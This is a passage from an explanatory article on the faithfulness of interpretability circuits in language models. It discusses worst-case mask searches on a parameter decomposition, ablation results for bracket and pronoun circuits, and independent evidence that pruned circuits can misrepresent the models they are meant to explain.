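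The second experiment is more convincing because ordinary ablation confirms it. After "<u,v" the intact model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit they found with worst-case masks has 158 parts, including five attention-output subcomponents in layer 1 (the second of the four layers, since the numbering starts at 0). They removed these five at the position of "v" and measured the probability of ">" again:

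| What remains in place | Probability of ">" without the five parts |
|---|---|
| The rest of the intact model | 0.015 |
| The rest of the circuit, everything else removed as the importance values direct | about 1.000 |
| The rest of the circuit, everything else under worst-case masks | 0.021 |

The five parts are jointly necessary in the intact model, but someone who tested them only inside the isolated circuit would conclude that they do nothing. The isolated circuit therefore fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which does not require a worst-case search.

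Ordinary ablation was also informative elsewhere in the bracket circuit. Removing one MLP subcomponent reduced the probability of ">" to 0.158, and removing another reduced it to 0.243, so each has single necessity if a large fall in probability counts as failure. Removing both reduced it to 0.046. Removing the layer 2 attention outputs reduced it to 0.02, and the model put more probability on other closing brackets, so it still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer determine which kind.

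In layer 3, removing all but one of the attention outputs hardly mattered (0.498), but removing the last one too destroyed the prediction. Braun and colleagues suspect that this last subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. If so, it would be necessary for the prediction without carrying any information about brackets.

### More search steps, more damage

The circuits above each concern one prediction. For the decomposition as a whole, the researchers ran a fresh search on 128 passages of 512 tokens and measured the average KL divergence from the intact model:

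| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. By 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than this uniform model because it is confident in the wrong tokens. Setting every decomposed matrix to zero gives a divergence of 67.2. The search reaches more than half of that while masking only what VPD marked as wholly or partly unimportant.

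Braun and colleagues say that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more, and that they would like it to be more robust. They don't think it should be completely robust, though, because a perfect search would also rule out decompositions that most people would accept.

The reason is interference. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, provided that it uses only a few at a time. The idle ones still add a little noise. Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, and on a given input each adds either 0.001 or −0.001 to the output, with random signs. Their sum is typically about

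$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1,$$

which the network can tolerate. A search that deletes the roughly 5,000 negative ones raises the sum to about 5. A random partial mask would typically change it by only 0.06 or so. No single idle circuit does anything of consequence, yet the strict condition would require the decomposition to call thousands of them important.

### One mask for many inputs

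Their remedy is to make the search use the same $r$ for a whole batch of inputs. An idle circuit that adds 0.001 on one input may subtract it on another, so a mask that exploits the noise on one passage does little on the next. In the example with 10,000 circuits, the best shared mask for $N$ unrelated inputs raises the average output by about

$$5\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}},$$

which is 0.35 for 128 inputs instead of 5 for one. A real flaw in the decomposition, by contrast, would affect many inputs in the same way, so a shared mask can still expose it.

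This fits how people use a decomposition. Someone who removes the subcomponents for biology will run the edited model on all kinds of text. The chosen mask is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if it does, the damage is limited to that input.

The training procedure only approximates this idea, because it uses a separate $r$ for each batch index and token position. These values carry over between training steps while the text changes, so they cannot easily fit any one passage. For evaluation, the researchers start a new search with a single $r$ per subcomponent for the whole batch, in case training has produced a decomposition that keeps the long-running search stuck where the masks do little damage.

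Because the figures up to 40.2 come from this restricted evaluation, noise that varies independently from passage to passage can't easily explain them. At least some of the damage probably comes from flaws that recur across inputs, which the shared mask is meant to reveal.

The single-prompt circuits had less protection against noise because each was trained on only one input. During training, the researchers let the search control only the subcomponents that VPD had already marked as having some importance on that prompt, and gave the others random masks. This keeps most idle subcomponents out of the search, but hundreds of subcomponents can remain, and the search can fit whatever noise they produce on that prompt.

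How much robustness a decomposition needs remains unsettled. Braun and colleagues suggest starting from the removals someone would realistically make and the inputs that person cares about. They tested an edit rather than a removal, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had deliberately chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. This small test of a practical standard doesn't establish how many search steps a decomposition should survive.

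### Are most published circuits unfaithful?

Braun and colleagues conclude from the pronoun and bracket experiments that the same problem probably affects every method that finds circuits by masking without a worst-case search. They say such methods make up a large part of the literature.

A circuit can fail a worst-case search over masks because it omits parts the model uses on ordinary inputs, or because it breaks under masks that nobody would ever apply. The failure alone does not show which explanation is right, and only the first would make the circuit a wrong account of the model's normal behaviour.

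The bracket result supports the complaint about omissions. A 14-part circuit for predicting ">" scored well when it ran alone, but the route the researchers traced through it bypasses layer 1 attention. The intact model nearly stops predicting ">" without that layer's attention outputs. The case is weaker for the pronoun. It would be stronger if "her" became less likely when the parts found only in the 150-part circuit were removed from the intact model, individually and in groups.

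Circuits that an optimiser selected for being small and scoring well should be distrusted, because the optimiser can choose what to delete as freely as the worst-case search can, but to raise the score instead of lowering it. In the interference example, it could delete the 5,000 negative contributors and raise the right answer's score by 5. The circuit would then outperform the full model because it lacks the contributors that lowered that score.

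The best independent evidence comes from Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained models like those in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and pruned them in nearly the same way, but replaced the pruned activations with zero instead of their average. There was no worst-case search. The circuits were small and looked sensible, and several checks went against them:

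- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow a clause about a man and "when" a clause about a woman. About 30 nodes gave over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task of choosing "he" or "she".
- In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. In the original model the same head attended strongly to the name.
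- One node separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the original.

A further check used sentences with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first. Drori pruned only on sentences whose names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that did well on the training sentences produced circuits that scored close to zero on same-gender sentences.

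Drori ran the circuits as intended, on ordinary sentences and without unusual masks, and they behaved differently from the model they were supposed to explain. This is much stronger evidence that the circuits are unfaithful than a failure under worst-case masks would be.

The evidence still comes from one pruning method. Drori thinks mean ablation, which the original study used, might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation also caused part of the problem, because it amplifies the few contributions that survive pruning. Holding the normalisation factors fixed made the circuits much larger, and improved performance on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

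Drori also listed the 20 nodes that did the most damage when removed from the full model, and found few of them in the circuits. But many of those nodes had dense activations with no clear meaning, and Drori suspects they merely keep later activations in their normal range, much like the last attention output in the bracket example. A circuit that omits such nodes is incomplete in one sense, but it may still describe how the model distinguishes between the answers.

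In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher from the parameter decomposition project reported seeing similar things. The researcher argued that, with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result with a very small circuit by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel. The researcher recommended ablating random or worst-case subsets instead of complete removal, but added that the worst-case search needs restrictions because it can also break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

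Other kinds of explanation have a related problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studied the type of replacement network that Anthropic used for circuit tracing. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, the replacement could match the model's outputs while turning a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step computations.

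Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary change in how some of these replacement networks are run also exposes a weakness. A version that replaces each MLP layer separately raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when every replacement received the original model's activations, as it had in training. When the replacements instead received activations altered by earlier replacements, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions.

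The warning is justified for circuits that an optimiser chose by masking, but there isn't enough evidence to apply it to most published circuits. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Drori ran a worst-case search on a published circuit. Researchers found many well-known circuits by measuring effects in the intact model, which leaves less room to delete components that counteract the behaviour being studied. These circuits can still fail, as the IOI circuit did in 2022 when Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit with a greedy search, a small worst-case search of a different kind.

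### The kind of necessity a failure supports

If a mask removes a set of parts and the behaviour fails, those parts are jointly necessary for the behaviour. If the mask only weakens some of the parts, the failure shows only that the behaviour cannot withstand that amount of weakening. Neither result shows which parts in the set matter.

A few more runs can narrow down the set of removed parts. The experimenter restores one part at a time, leaving it restored if the behaviour still fails and removing it again if the behaviour returns. This continues until restoring any one of the parts still removed would rescue the behaviour. Each of those parts then has contextual necessity.

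That can be a very weak claim. In the interference example, suppose the behaviour fails when the sum rises by more than 2. Deleting 2,000 negative circuits leaves the behaviour intact, but deleting one more breaks it. Each of the 2,001 is therefore contextually necessary, although each only adds noise. A small remaining set would be far more interesting, especially if its members still mattered on new inputs.

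If the search finds no mask that makes the decomposition fail, that is evidence that the components marked important are sufficient, not that they are necessary. In the either-suffices network, importance values of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ pass under every permitted mask, so worst-case masks do not penalize the decomposition for omitting $b$. This helps explain why Vigouroux and Sharkey still found redundant mechanisms missing after training with such masks.

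Showing that a single part is necessary requires removing only that part from the intact network, as with the two MLP subcomponents in the bracket experiment. Even then, the result applies to a part found in one run of the decomposition. When Braun and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01, so the runs agree far more than expected by chance, but a subcomponent that is necessary in one decomposition may have no close equivalent in another.
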